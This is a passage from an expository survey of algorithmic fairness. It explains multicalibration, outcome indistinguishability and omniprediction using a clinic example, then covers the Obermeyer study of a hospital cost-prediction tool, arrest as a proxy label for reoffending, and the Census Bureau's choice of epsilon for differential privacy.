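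Fazelpour and Lipton give an example in which a fairness criterion leads to a bad result. Researchers used data from computer science graduate admissions to study algorithms that must select men and women at equal rates without looking at gender. Such an algorithm could do this only by favouring applicants who resembled women in other ways, such as their choice of subfield. It raised the scores of applicants in human–computer interaction, which already had more women, and lowered those of applicants in machine learning, which penalised women in the subfields that had the fewest of them.

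Fazelpour and Lipton admit that non-ideal theory needs value judgements too. Someone has to decide which causes of a disparity matter and who is responsible for them, and a developer may know little about either. They still consider the criteria useful for detecting disparities that deserve investigation. The clinic's 23-point gap in false positive rates would be a good reason to ask why patients who take the bus miss more appointments. The clinic can't control the buses, but it can stop recording people who arrive ten minutes late as absent.

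## 2018 onward: multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

A score can be calibrated and still ignore differences between patients in the same group, as when the clinic gives every bus patient 0.5 and every driver 0.3. From 2018, computer scientists strengthened calibration by requiring it within very many groups at once. This is the strongest technical answer to the conflict between fairness criteria, because it improves predictions for small groups with almost no loss of overall accuracy. It leaves several value choices open and makes some of them easier to see.

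### Calibration in many groups at once

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender with the same fault as the clinic. The lender earns most by studying applicants outside a poor community, so it assigns everyone inside the community the same low estimated chance of repaying a mortgage. That estimate may be right for the community on average, but members who would repay can't get loans.

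Requiring a tool to be accurate for every possible group would rule out all imperfect tools, because a critic can always wait for the outcomes, gather the people whom the tool underrated and call them a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds such a group and wonders whether the developer neglected its members or they were lucky. They think the answer depends on whether anyone could have identified the group beforehand. If a simple rule applied to the available data would have done so, the developer should have got its members' scores right.

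A developer who accepts this standard first chooses a collection of groups, C, and a tolerance, α, such as 0.05. C might contain every group defined by a combination of four recorded traits, such as new patients under 30 who work shifts and live outside the city. The groups can overlap, and they need not be defined by race or sex.

- A score is *α-calibrated* on a group if, for every value *v*, the members with a score of *v* have an average true probability within α of *v*. The developer may leave out a fraction α of the group.
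- A score is *α-multicalibrated* on C if it is α-calibrated on every group in C.

The "true probability" here is a person's chance of the outcome given all the information the tool has. Nobody can observe it for one person, but the average across a large group will be close to the share of members who have the outcome.

### How the algorithm corrects the scores

The learning algorithm is short:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5.
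2. For each group in C and each score, pick out the members of the group who have that score. Skip any set too small to measure reliably.
3. Compare their average score with the rate of the outcome among them. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the scores of everyone in the set.
4. Repeat until no set needs correcting.

Suppose 100 of the clinic's bus patients have a score of 0.5 and 50 of them miss their appointments. The score is calibrated for these 100 patients as a group. The clinic also knows which of them work shifts and which have visited before.

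| | New patients | Returning patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift workers | 20 of 25 missed (0.8) | 15 of 25 missed (0.6) | 35 of 50 missed (0.7) |
| Other patients | 10 of 25 missed (0.4) | 5 of 25 missed (0.2) | 15 of 50 missed (0.3) |
| All | 30 of 50 missed (0.6) | 20 of 50 missed (0.4) | 50 of 100 missed (0.5) |

If C contains only shift workers and other patients, the algorithm raises the first group's score to 0.7, lowers the second's to 0.3 and stops. If C also contains new and returning patients, it then checks the new patients who now have a score of 0.7. They missed 80% of their appointments, so it raises their score to 0.8. After three more such corrections, the score in each of the four inner cells equals that cell's rate.

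The algorithm must stop because every correction reduces the scores' total squared error. If the rates in the four inner cells are the patients' true probabilities, the original scores have a total squared error of 25 × (0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.3²) = 5. Correcting for shift work reduces this total to 1, and correcting for visit history reduces it to 0. In general, when *n* people's scores are wrong by *d* on average, shifting them by *d* reduces the total by *n* × *d*². The algorithm corrects only sets and errors above a minimum size, so each correction removes at least a fixed amount, and the total can't fall below zero. The maximum number of corrections depends on the tolerance and the size of the smallest group, but not on how many groups C contains.

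Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy. A developer can start from any existing tool instead of from 0.5, and correcting it will raise its average squared error slightly at most. Corrections that change the scores a lot make them more accurate. By contrast, the repair that gave the library's tool equalized odds flagged some people at random. A lender that lumps a whole community together therefore can't claim that separating out the reliable borrowers would make its predictions worse.

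Going from a thousand groups to a million roughly doubles the data the method needs but multiplies its running time by about a thousand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can avoid this slowdown in general, because a fast method would also solve a learning problem that researchers believe is hard. A developer can avoid it if the groups in C have a convenient structure, or if the true probabilities follow a pattern simple enough to learn directly. Otherwise, someone has to limit the groups in C.

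### Regrouping the same patients

The table shows why the choice of groups matters to individuals. A returning patient who works shifts scores 0.5 if C contains no smaller groups, 0.7 if the clinic groups patients by shift work, 0.4 if it groups them by visit history, and 0.6 if C includes both traits. Each score is calibrated on the groups that produced it. If the clinic gives away the slots of patients who score above 0.5, she loses hers in two of the four cases, although nothing about her has changed.

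The score of 0.6 is the most defensible because it uses the most information. But her score might change again if the clinic also recorded whether patients have to arrange child care.

### Tests that compare real and simulated outcomes

A clinic may predict that a patient has a 60% chance of missing an appointment, but she will either miss it or come, so nobody can observe the 60%. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) suggests judging predictions by the records they would produce. A computer could simulate the clinic's records by marking each patient "missed" with a probability equal to that patient's score. A predictor has *outcome indistinguishability* if no test in a chosen class can distinguish the simulated records from the real ones.

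Each test is a program that examines a record and returns 1 or 0. For every test in the class, the predictor must satisfy

|Pr(test returns 1 on a real record) − Pr(test returns 1 on a simulated record)| ≤ a small tolerance.

Dwork and her co-authors, three of whom had also worked on multicalibration, describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. They distinguish four levels of access:

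- *No access*: the board sees patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes, but not the program's predictions.
- *Sample access*: the board also sees the prediction for each patient in the files.
- *Oracle access*: the board can also enter any other patient's details and see what the program predicts.
- *Code access*: the board can read the program itself.

When the tests have no access to the scores, passing them is essentially equivalent to *multi-accuracy*, which requires scores to be right on average in every group in a collection. Each group has its own test. The test for shift workers returns 1 if a record belongs to a shift worker who missed the appointment. It returns 1 for 35 of the clinic's 100 real records, but for only about 25 of 100 simulated records if every patient has a score of 0.5. The gap of 10 percentage points is the group's share of the patients (0.5) times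 the error in its average score (0.2). The gap disappears once the algorithm has corrected the scores.

Sample access corresponds in the same way to multicalibration. Suppose that each of 100 patients has a 50% chance of missing an appointment, but a tool randomly gives half of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The average score is right, so a board that sees only outcomes notices nothing. A board that also sees the scores will notice that about half of the patients with a score of 1 came, whereas in the simulated records all of them would have missed their appointments. ProPublica had roughly this level of access to COMPAS, since it had defendants' scores and records of their later arrests.

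At these two levels, a predictor that passes needs to be only moderately more complex than the tests, however complicated the real world is. With oracle or code access, its size can grow exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. Dwork and colleagues give strong evidence that this is unavoidable. They assume that a well-studied problem, counting the groups of points in a network where every point is linked to every other, is as hard as it seems. Under that assumption, in some situations no efficient predictor can pass even simple tests with oracle access.

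The proof uses tests that check some of the predictor's answers against others. Suppose the predictor must solve a series of puzzles, each harder than the last. A small program can't solve a hard puzzle alone, but it can check the predictor's answer to one by combining the predictor's answers to several easier ones. By repeating this, simple tests can force the predictor to solve puzzles much harder than any they could solve themselves.

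Dwork and colleagues conclude that if courts use risk scores, auditors should at least be able to query the tools, because auditors could then run much stronger tests with the same computing power. Their proof uses specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show how much more an audit of COMPAS would have found. But it does show that having a file of past scores isn't always as useful to an auditor as being able to query the tool.

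Passing every test does not make a predictor correct. Suppose half the patients are certain to miss their appointments and half are certain to come, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A score of 0.5 for everyone will pass, although it is wrong for every patient. Dwork and colleagues consider such a score the best understanding that limited computing power allows, and acknowledge that the same methods can produce an incorrect model that no efficient inspection would expose.

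### One predictor for many purposes

Developers usually train a tool to minimise a *loss function*, a formula for how bad each possible mistake is, so they must decide how to weigh the mistakes before training starts. *Omniprediction* postpones that decision. *Scaffolding Sets* (Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as learning one predictor that users can later adapt to minimise any loss function in a given class. Researchers have used multicalibration to build such predictors.

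Weather forecasts already work this way, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains. A person who minds getting wet three times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day should take one whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. Someone who minds both equally should take one only when it is above 50%. If the forecasts are calibrated, each threshold is the best one for the person who uses it, and the forecaster doesn't need to know either person's preferences.

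Two clinics could share the corrected scores in the same way. The first thinks that taking a slot from a patient who would have come is three times as bad as leaving a slot empty, so it gives away only slots with scores above 0.75, those of the 25 new shift workers. The second thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, so it gives away slots with scores above 0.5, those of all 50 shift workers. If an empty slot counts as one point of harm, the first clinic expects 45 points and the second 30. If everybody had a score of 0.5, both would expect 50.

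This is close to Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report probabilities and leave decisions to officials. Omniprediction makes his proposal practical for disagreements about how to weigh false positives against false negatives, because the developer doesn't have to take a side.

Omniprediction does less for other disagreements. The first clinic might decide that losing an appointment hurts shift workers more than other patients, because they can't easily book another. It would then need predictions that are reliable for each group with different stakes. Höltgen notes that if users wanted to compare every possible combination of decisions, not only simple thresholds, the predictions would have to be perfect. In its basic form, omniprediction also adds up the losses from decisions person by person, whereas requiring equal false positive rates means comparing groups.

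### Unequal error rates remain

Suppose the clinic uses the corrected scores and gives away every slot with a score above 0.5. All 15 shift workers who would have come lose their appointments, and none of the 35 other patients who would have come do. The false positive rate is 100% for shift workers and 0% for the others. When everybody had a score of 0.5, the clinic gave away no slots and both rates were 0%, so the better predictions created the disparity. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to multicalibrated scores too.

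Hébert-Johnson and colleagues knew this and defended calibration with a weather example. A year in advance, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that the forecast hurt tourism, because her two sunny days were as sunny as B's eight but had a much higher predicted chance of rain. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reply that nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones beforehand. Long defends calibration in the same way.

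They also mention Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Lowering Ashkenazi customers' predicted risks to equalize error rates would only mislead them. Multicalibration would require a genomics company to predict accurately within the Ashkenazi population instead of relying on ancestry alone.

Both examples concern information, where people usually want an accurate number. In the clinic, though, a punctual shift worker loses something that another patient gains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equal error rates are sometimes the better aim, but they chose to strengthen calibration, which favours Northpointe's side of its dispute with ProPublica.

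### Choosing the groups and the outcome

Multicalibration reduces how much anyone has to decide about groups. Anti-discrimination laws protect groups that legislators have listed, often after long campaigns. Burhanpurkar and colleagues consider a group whose members have been subordinated for so long that they accept their mistreatment as justified. If the collection C contains every group that a small program can recognise from the data, and this group is one of them, its members get calibrated scores without campaigning for them.

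Somebody still has to decide which traits to record, how complicated the rules defining groups can be, and how small a group can be. If the clinic has 5,000 patients and sets the minimum group size at 1%, its 30 deaf patients have no guarantee as a group. A poor choice of groups can also make the standard meaningless. Burhanpurkar and colleagues point out that a predictor that gives everyone the population average is multicalibrated if the groups in C have nothing to do with the outcome.

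They looked for a way to choose the groups from the data. *Scaffolding sets* are a small collection of groups such that any predictor multicalibrated on them must be close to the true probabilities. The natural candidates are groups whose members all have the same true probability, such as the four inner cells of the clinic's table. If everyone in a cell has a 60% chance of missing an appointment, only a score of 0.6 is calibrated there. Their method finds such groups using the inner layers of a neural network, which condense a person's data into a few numbers.

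Burhanpurkar and colleagues prove that the method works under certain technical assumptions. On synthetic data, where they knew the true probabilities, its estimates were closer to those probabilities than the estimates of a neural network trained on the same data. With real data the true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can confirm that the search has succeeded. They therefore suggest adding any demographic groups that people care about to the collection. This protects those groups even if the search fails, but someone still has to name them.

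Multicalibration cannot correct a badly chosen outcome, whichever groups it covers. If the receptionist records bus patients who arrive late as absent, a multicalibrated tool will accurately predict those records in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write that, of the parts of a theory of algorithmic fairness that multicalibration does not address, unfair data is the most important. They add that preferential treatment might be justified even with perfect data, for instance if a community's low salaries result from past discrimination. The score also does not determine whether the clinic should respond to a high risk by giving the slot away or by offering the patient a lift.

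### Which group gives a score its meaning?

Calibration is appealing largely because a calibrated score is supposed to mean the same thing whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this idea is mistaken because real people belong to many groups. She imagines an algorithm that gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% risk. Among white people with that score, 80% have the outcome, and the same is true of 20-year-olds. Among women with that score, the figure is 67.5%, and among 20-year-old white women it is 70%. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, but this doesn't settle what a judge should believe about Emily. Philosophers call the question of which group's rate to apply to an individual the *reference class problem*.

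Hu thinks the field overlooked this problem because its examples are so simple. The people in Hedden's example differ only in which room they are in, and the students in Long's differ only in their discussion group, so the question of which group is relevant does not arise.

Hu considers multicalibration an improvement only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. Any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated on some group, such as the people it is wrong about. If officials knew the right group for each person, they could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need the assurance of calibration. She leaves open that some other argument might support calibration as a requirement of fairness.

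Höltgen responds to an earlier version of the problem, by the philosopher Alan Hájek, and denies that it is a problem. He holds that every probability comes from a method that somebody built by choosing what to take into account and how to turn it into a number, and that there is no single true probability. In his view, when doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, she could rightly call it her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on their model. Since different methods are calibrated on different sets of people, Höltgen recommends choosing one "that promises calibration on sets of interest".

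This is good advice for someone making many similar decisions, like the owner of the umbrella. It also doesn't require a perfect predictor, which no real tool could be. But it doesn't answer Hu's objection about fairness, because people can disagree about which sets are of interest. To fill its slots, the clinic needs only scores that are right on average for the patients whose appointments it gives away. The returning shift worker may want the clinic to consider her visit history, and a patient whose child is often ill may want it to record that too.

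Höltgen also recognises that his account gives less support to rare and serious decisions, such as the choice of treatment for breast cancer. A person makes too few such decisions to expect calibration across them, and he suggests that caution may be more sensible than relying on averages. Judges and doctors use risk scores for decisions that may be just as serious for the people concerned, even if routine for the institution.

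## 2019: health-care cost as a stand-in for medical need

A 2019 study examined a tool that American hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care. The tool predicted how much each patient would cost, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. The study found that cost was a badly chosen outcome, a problem that multicalibration can't correct.

### How the tool selected patients

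Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. This care is expensive, so places are scarce, and health systems use commercial software to choose patients. The industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools. The paper did not name the seller, but *Common healthcare algorithm biased*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cited the *Wall Street Journal* in identifying it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

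The tool gave each patient a yearly risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors received information about those above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, which outside researchers rarely get for a commercial product. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so they had to be sicker than white patients to qualify.

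### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, average spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

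Cost differs from need because an illness costs an insurer money only when the patient gets treatment. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and costs $7,200. A tool that predicts both costs perfectly will give the first patient a higher score, so more accurate cost predictions would not remove the difference.

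Obermeyer and colleagues draw on earlier research to list possible reasons for the gap in spending, including poor transport, demands from jobs or children, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They do not estimate how much each contributes.

The standard fairness criteria would not have exposed the problem. Calibration and equal error rates both compare predictions with recorded outcomes. If the recorded outcome is cost, missing an expensive patient counts as a false negative, but missing a very ill patient with small bills counts as a correct prediction. Equal selection rates don't depend on outcomes, but that criterion would have wrongly suggested that the tool favoured Black patients, who made up 12% of the sample and about 18% of those who automatically qualified.

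### Changing the label

To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated selecting patients without it. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. News reports that the tool had cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half rest on this simulation, which used patients' actual health during the year, something no one could have known in advance.

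A second experiment shows what a hospital could achieve in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, one avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

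| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models performed similarly by ordinary standards of accuracy, but the share of Black patients almost doubled from the first row to the last.

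Doctors' judgement did little to correct the original scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

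The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study came out, the company and the researchers were still working on a version for general use.

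### How developers come to choose a label

Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label "perhaps the single most important decision" in developing a prediction tool, yet developers often make it for practical reasons. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a case that one of them observed while working for six months as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads.

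The team first decided that a good lead was someone a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team used credit scores instead, and then simplified the question to whether a person's score was above 500. The hospital tool depended on a similar chain of proxies. Health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most, assumed these were the patients with the greatest need, and used software that measured need by cost.

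The car-loan team's two versions would have treated borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of a loan but reproduced the dealers' existing preferences. The cutoff at 500 would have excluded many people, though it might have introduced dealers to customers they usually ignored. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which version is fairer. The team never discussed the question, because it based its choices on the data it had and the cost of getting more. The company halted the project when the model could not reliably separate people just above 500 from people just below.

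### Poor measures and disputed targets

Besides measuring an accepted target poorly, a label can accurately measure a target that some people reject. Passi and Barocas give an example of the second problem. Some American universities predict how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. A $20,000 scholarship that would cover one poor student's tuition can be split among four wealthier students, who pay the rest of their tuition and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. The predictions may be very accurate, but critics object to using financial aid this way.

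Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a way to tell these problems apart. They borrow the idea of a *construct* from the social sciences. A construct is something like need or intelligence that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from other data. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to measure. It is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, several of which cost fails:

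- *Content validity* asks whether the measure covers what the construct covers and nothing else. Cost reflects access to care as well as health.
- *Predictive validity* asks whether the measure predicts related facts that were not used to calculate it. Black and white patients with the same predicted costs did not have the same health.
- *Consequential validity* asks what happens when people use the measure. Hospitals that used cost gave less help to patients who already received less care.

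Jacobs and Wallach also see a warning sign in the fact that only 18% of the selected patients were Black. This is weaker evidence, because the figure was higher than the Black share of the sample. Comparing patients' health at equal scores reveals the fault.

They distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed construct from disputes over what the construct means, which they argue are about values. They place the COMPAS dispute in the second category. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that grade other models' answers. The same question arises when developers treat people's comparisons of answers as a measure of what people want.

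By this standard, using cost was largely an error. The tool's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. The manufacturer accepted the finding and began to change the label. In February 2020, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus wrote in *Nature* that the algorithm was "now known to underestimate the health needs of black patients". *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the case to explain why evaluators should ask whether a tool's label is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

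Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable choice of label, because the programmes exist partly to save money. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care. In the table above, the model trained on chronic conditions captured almost as large a share of avoidable costs as the one trained on total costs (18.2% against 18.7%). A hospital interested only in preventing expensive emergencies would therefore have lost very little by using the chronic-condition label, and would have done best with avoidable costs.

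Choosing a measure to replace cost is harder. Counting chronic conditions gives equal weight to illnesses of very different severity, so a patient with obesity and high blood pressure can count as needier than a patient with cancer alone. The count also depends on diagnoses, which people who rarely see a doctor may not have. A hospital could instead give priority to the patients most likely to die, those in the most pain, or those whom extra nursing would help most. Better data would show which patients each rule selects, but the hospital would still have to decide which patients should come first. The manufacturer's combined label involves a similar decision about how to weigh cost against health.

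### Re-arrest as a label for reoffending

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used new arrests as a proxy for new crimes. Passi and Barocas explain that ordinary testing doesn't show how much the two differ, because developers usually test a tool on the same kind of records they trained it on. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well the tool predicts arrests. Jacobs and Wallach point out that comparing COMPAS with other risk scores doesn't help much either, because other tools also use arrests.

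Arrest counts can greatly distort differences in crime. If police make 30 arrests in each of two neighbourhoods, but an offence leads to arrest 10% of the time in the first and 15% in the second, then people committed about 300 offences in the first and 200 in the second. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses this calculation, with arrest rates estimated from national surveys, to study unrecorded crime among people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas.

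Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel showed in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) that more information can make such a tool worse. If two people each have three past arrests and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that resident probably committed fewer offences to acquire the same record. That resident may therefore be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as an input will raise this person's score when it should lower it. In general, the researchers advise leaving out an input if, after accounting for the model's other inputs, it is linked to the proxy in one direction and to the real target in the other.

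Applying this advice requires knowing how the information relates to the real target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on both spending and need for the hospital patients. They had no record of true offending for the 25,918 felony arrests they studied, so they had to simulate it under various assumptions. They think it may be impossible to estimate the risk of true offending directly.

A developer also cannot assume that arrests always exaggerate offending by Black people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. But in its data on violent crimes known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, arrest rates for assault and robbery were generally higher for white offenders, largely because police made fewer arrests in places where more of the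 offenders were Black. One possible explanation is that police put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims were Black.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) blames COMPAS's bias on "the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy for reoffending". That fairly describes where the bias enters, but a court has fewer alternatives than a hospital. The hospital already had a better measure of need in its medical records, whereas convictions and arrests for violent crime are also imperfect proxies for offending.

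The target is also open to dispute. The documentation for COMPAS defines recidivism as a new arrest for any misdemeanor or felony, so arrests for shoplifting and armed robbery count as the same outcome. Even with a complete record of every offence, a county would have to decide whether the chance that a defendant will shoplift justifies keeping him in jail.

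## 2018 to 2026: choosing the privacy parameter for the US Census

The disputes over COMPAS and the hospital tool were about which criterion to apply or which outcome to predict. The US Census Bureau faced a narrower choice in protecting the privacy of people who answered the 2020 census. It adopted one mathematical definition of privacy, then had to decide how much accuracy to give up for it, largely by choosing a number called epsilon. The choice led to lawsuits and years of argument, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the method.

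### Why the Bureau changed its methods

From 1790 to 1840, US marshals posted census results in the town square so that neighbours could correct them. This made people wary of answering, and federal law now forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would identify a person's answers. But the Bureau publishes billions of statistics, including some about single blocks with only a few residents. States use these statistics to draw voting districts, and federal agencies use them to distribute at least $675 billion a year.

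From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected unusual households mainly by *swapping* their records with those of households in nearby areas. It kept the details secret because publishing them would have weakened the protection, so nobody outside the Bureau could tell how much swapping had distorted the data.

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone with enough statistics about a database can rebuild the individual records in it. Suppose two women and a man live on a block, and the Bureau publishes the average age of all three (40) and of the women (35). The three ages add up to 120 and the women's ages to 70, so the man is 50. Someone with a commercial list of names, addresses and ages can then identify him, and other census tables may reveal his race.

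After the 2010 census, the Bureau made John Abowd, a Cornell economist, its chief scientist, and he led a team that tried this attack on the Bureau's own tables. According to *Census TopDown* (2022), staff rebuilt the answers of tens of millions of people and correctly identified those people. The Bureau decided in 2017 that its older methods would not be enough for the 2020 census, and announced in 2018 that it would use *differential privacy*.

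### The guarantee

Cynthia Dwork, who later co-wrote *Fairness Through Awareness*, published the definition with three colleagues in 2006. An agency meets it by adding random noise to statistics before it releases them. Take two versions of the census data that differ in only one person's record. For any set of results the agency might publish, differential privacy requires that

Pr(results from one version) ≤ e^ε × Pr(results from the other version),

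where e is about 2.718 and ε, or epsilon, is a number the agency chooses. The condition must hold whichever person's record differs. An outsider therefore learns little more about a person than if the agency had replaced her record with a made-up one.

A smaller epsilon (ε) gives more privacy. Suppose a landlord knows that 19 other people live on a block and thinks there is a 50% chance that a tenant's boyfriend also lives there, which would break the lease. An exact count of 20 would prove that he does. Under differential privacy, the published count can multiply the landlord's odds that he lives there by at most e^ε.

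More privacy makes the count less accurate. A common method draws the noise from a *Laplace distribution*, a sharply peaked curve centred on zero. One person's record can change a headcount by at most one, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε. The table shows the effect on the block of 20 people.

| Epsilon | Standard deviation of the noise | Range containing 95% of possible published counts | Highest the landlord's 50% can rise |
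|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | −10 to 50 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 17 to 23 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 19.7 to 20.3 | 99.995% |

Noise does the most damage to statistics about small places, since an error of 14 would hardly matter in a town of 20,000. Privacy losses also add up. An agency that publishes ten counts about the same people, each with an epsilon of 0.1, has a total epsilon of at most 1. It therefore divides a *privacy-loss budget* among its statistics. The agency can publish the amount of noise without weakening the protection, unlike the details of swapping, so users can allow for the noise.

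Under this definition, the agency limits only what outsiders can learn about a resident from the inclusion of that resident's own record in the data. People can still draw conclusions from the statistics. If a table shows that 95% of a town is white, anyone can guess that a given resident is white.

### The top-down algorithm

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, describe how the Bureau produced the data that states use for redistricting. It sorted people into 2,016 types by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and kind of housing. Across almost 5.9 million blocks, this makes nearly 12 billion counts, almost all of them zero. The algorithm has four steps:

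1. Add noise to counts for the whole country and for every state, county, tract, block group and block. Each level uses a share of the budget.
2. Find the table of whole, non-negative numbers for the country that best fits the noisy counts.
3. Do the same for the states, requiring them to add up to the national table, and continue down to the blocks.
4. Turn the block tables into a list of artificial individual records, from which the Bureau's existing software can produce the published tables.

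The Bureau kept some statistics, called *invariants*, exact. These were each state's total population, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied prisons, dormitories and similar facilities in each block. The Constitution requires an "actual Enumeration" for dividing House seats among the states, and the Bureau already shared address counts with local governments. An invariant has an infinite epsilon, but the Bureau left invariants out when it calculated total epsilon.

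Requiring whole, non-negative numbers introduced errors of its own. If nobody of a certain type lives on a block, the noisy count may be −2 or +2. The algorithm turns −2 into zero but may keep +2, so very small counts tend to rise, and larger ones must fall because the totals are fixed. Much of the later criticism concerned this step. The Bureau needed it mainly because it lacked the time and money to replace the software used in the next step, but officials also expected negative population counts to confuse judges and lawyers.

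### Who chose epsilon

The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior Bureau officials, chose epsilon. It generally started from an accuracy target and asked for the smallest epsilon that would meet it. For redistricting, staff aimed to get the share of the largest racial or ethnic group right to within five percentage points in at least 95% of places with 500 or more people. Choosing these thresholds was as much a judgement about what mattered as choosing epsilon directly.

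Staff also had to decide how to divide the privacy budget. People who draw districts need accurate racial data for blocks, while demographers who estimate population between censuses need accurate age data for counties. Allocating more of the budget to one use leaves less for the other.

The Bureau tested successive versions on 2010 data and released the results so that users could comment. The table gives the total epsilon for each.

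| Version | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 4.4 |
| April 2021 (two versions) | 4.4 and 11.1 |
| June 2021, the final setting | 18.2 |

From September 2020 the Bureau used a slightly looser definition, which allows a tiny probability that the limit fails. In June 2021 it announced a final epsilon of 17.14 for data about people and 2.47 for data about housing, which add up to 19.61. The 18.2 in the table comes from a more accurate way of combining the two, which Abowd and colleagues describe.

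The final increase came after demographers and other users asked for better statistics for purposes other than redistricting. With an epsilon of 18.2, the landlord's odds could in theory rise by a factor of about 80 million, which is no real limit. That worst case assumes somebody uses every statistic at once, and each count had only a share of the budget. Even so, people could no longer judge how private the data were from epsilon alone.

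In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) had already argued that no technical method could choose epsilon. Computer scientists can work out the best accuracy available at each level of privacy, but society has to choose which level to use. They recommend the level at which a little more privacy is worth exactly the accuracy lost. For the 20-person block, reducing epsilon from 10 to 1 increases the error by about one person and lowers the landlord's confidence from near certainty to 73%. Reducing it again to 0.1 increases the error by about 13 people and lowers his confidence only to 52.5%. Many people would accept the first reduction but not the second.

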